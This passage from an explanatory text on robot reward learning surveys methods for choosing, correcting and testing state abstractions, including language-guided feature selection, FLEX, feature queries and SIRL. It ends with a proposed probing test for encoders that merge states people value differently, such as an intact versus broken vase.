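Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large pretrained model for λ̂ and fitting the weights to human feedback. They cite research that found such models represent many human concepts linearly. Their work is theoretical, and they call the proposal preliminary. But the vase example supports one part of it, taking the features from a broadly trained model rather than from an agent that has learned only from R.

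### Choosing features through language

Some methods let people shape the abstraction by describing the task. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), the system starts with an instruction such as "Bring me something to drink water out of." It lists the objects in the scene and asks GPT-4, a language model, which object types and colours are relevant. It then blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot learns from demonstrations using only what remains.

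The researchers tested this on 13 simulated tasks, in an environment with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, the robot succeeded more often than robots that learned by ordinary imitation. In a study with 18 people, correcting GPT-4's list took significantly less time than choosing the features by hand, and the resulting policies worked about as well.

These tests give little evidence about values that nobody mentions. In both tasks that involved avoiding something, the instruction named it, as in "Sweep the block without touching the pan." An instruction to deliver a box doesn't name the vase, so the system could blank it out. One variant also gives the robot the original image, which is safer if the task changes later.

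#### Looking for unexplained behaviour

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, present a method for identifying preferences that an instruction leaves out. A user who asks a robot to throw away a can may also want it to keep away from electronics, but the instruction gives no reason to keep a laptop or a drill in the abstraction. The method searches the user's demonstrations for pairs of scenes that have the same abstraction but where the user behaved differently. It then asks a language model what preference could explain the difference. If the model is unsure, the method asks the user.

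This method searches directly for harmful merging. In the vase example, an owner might demonstrate the long route past an intact vase and the short route past a broken one. Both scenes are in block A, so the method would flag the pair. It can then add the missing feature because it still has the original images. However, the method depends on the owner having demonstrated both cases.

The researchers tested nine simulated scenarios with 20 demonstrations each. The method tended to do better than abstractions based on the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four scenarios. On a real four-legged robot, a policy trained on a person's demonstrations of steering around a drill also steered around a laptop. Most failures occurred in describing the scene, for instance when the system detected an object but couldn't name it properly.

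#### Correcting the feature list

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets people correct the features as they use it. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and mask (remove) features that no longer seem relevant, such as a wooden bowl. The table shows its results in simulated navigation tasks, scored from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best).

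| Correction needed | Only adds features | Starts with all features and removes some | One open-ended request to a language model | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm through five stages with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives at understanding what they meant. But the researchers had told them which preference to convey, so the study didn't test whether people remember to mention what they themselves care about.

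Masking also has a risk that these scores don't measure. Removing the bowl counts as correct because the task's designers decided it was a distraction. If the bowl were an heirloom, the robot would have ignored it because of a remark about a laptop. The researchers acknowledge that their system relies on a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

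### Asking about particular features

People can leave out things they know matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have had too much else to attend to, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

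Their method compares how much each feature varies in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated ones, some of which take the feature into account and some of which ignore it. It picks out the features the person probably neglected, and the robot asks for new demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers told participants all four aims, including keeping the cup away from people and from the laptop, and repeated them before each condition. They then measured how much new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst behaviour.

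| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |

The differences are small but statistically significant. They reflect both the robot naming the neglected feature and the learning algorithm giving that feature extra weight, which it did only when the robot had named it. The robot also named the right feature every time, which it wouldn't do in practice. Still, watching the robot's behaviour helped no more than having no guidance. An owner who watches a delivery robot may likewise not notice what it is neglecting.

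When the robot asks about features by name, it can ask only about those on its list, so it won't ask about the vase if the vase isn't listed. In some of the simulated tests, a language model had already removed from the list the features it classified as irrelevant.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

People can judge that two outcomes differ without naming the feature responsible or deciding how much it matters. *SIRL* (2023) uses these judgements to train an encoder for robot trajectories. In one example, a robot arm stays far from a laptop and holds a cup on its side. The trained encoder represents this trajectory similarly to others with those two properties, even if they differ in other ways.

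A common loss for this kind of training uses three examples. If a person judges that a is more like b than like c, the loss is

max( 0, ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(c)‖² + m )

The loss is zero only when c is further from a than b is by at least the margin m, a small positive number. Suppose a and b are two deliveries that leave the vase intact, and c is one that breaks it. An encoder that ignores the vase may give a and c the same code, in which case the loss is at least m. Training then pushes the encoder to record the vase, and nobody has to choose a penalty for breaking it.

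Similarity judgements are useful when people agree that something matters but disagree about how much. *SIRL* compares them with the same number of questions about which trajectory people prefer, and with an encoder that learns by reconstruction. However, a person's judgement depends on what they noticed. Someone watching a robot's arm may call two deliveries similar even though a vase broke in the background in one of them.

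### A test for merged states

A designer with a trained encoder can check whether it has merged states that people would judge differently. The test combines the search for unexplained pairs with the usual methods of probing a network:

1. Collect pairs of scenes that people judge differently, along with control pairs that they judge the same. The two scenes in a pair should differ in as little else as possible. Some people should judge the scenes outside the task, and some should judge the same pair twice, to show how consistent their answers are.
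2. Encode both scenes in each pair and measure the distance between their codes. Compare this with the distance between two photographs of the same scene.
3. Train a probe to identify the difference, such as whether the vase is intact, from the code alone. Test it on new scenes, and train the same kind of probe on the original images for comparison.
4. Train a model to predict people's scores from the code and the action alone. Compare its errors with those of a model that also receives the original image.

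In the last step, the designer should include rare cases in the sample of scenes much more often than they occur in real life. Suppose people's scores match R_H, and a model uses only the robot's location. If half the vases in the sample are intact, the model's average squared error for the short route is at least 6.25. If 1% are intact, the error is only about 0.25, which ordinary variation in people's scores could easily hide.

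#### What a failure shows

If the encoder gives two scenes exactly the same code, retraining the later layers won't let the agent tell them apart. The designer has to retrain the encoder or give the agent another source of information.

A small distance is less conclusive, because later layers could amplify it. As the Othello experiments showed, if a probe succeeds on the images but fails on the codes, the designer should try other kinds of probe before concluding that the information is gone.

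If the models in the last step also fail on the images, the encoder may not be the cause. People may disagree with one another, or they may be using a value-laden category, such as "precious", that depends on something the camera can't show. If the probe finds the vase but the scores still don't fit the code, people are probably reacting to some other difference that the encoder has lost.

A failed test doesn't prove that the agent will cause harm. As with any unsupported reward, harm depends on whether the best action differs between the merged states.

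#### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the code contains enough information to reproduce people's judgements of the test scenes, but the agent may not use that information, as the taxi networks' failures after detours illustrate. To check whether it does, the designer can freeze the encoder and retrain the rest of the agent on the corrected reward, as one could with the CoinRun agents.

If the agent plans with a learned model, the designer should repeat the test on predicted states, because an encoder may record the vase's current condition perfectly while the model predicts its future condition no better than chance. The designer should also repeat the test after any further training on R, which could remove the information without lowering the agent's score.

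Evaluators can give a pass by mistake, as when the camera angle hides the broken vase from the owner. It helps to tell them what happened or let them inspect the scene afterwards.

The test also covers only the differences somebody thought to include. If an encoder had merged 5% of the distinctions that people value, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the merged ones. But nobody has a full list to sample from, and the pairs people suggest will mostly involve things they already have in mind.
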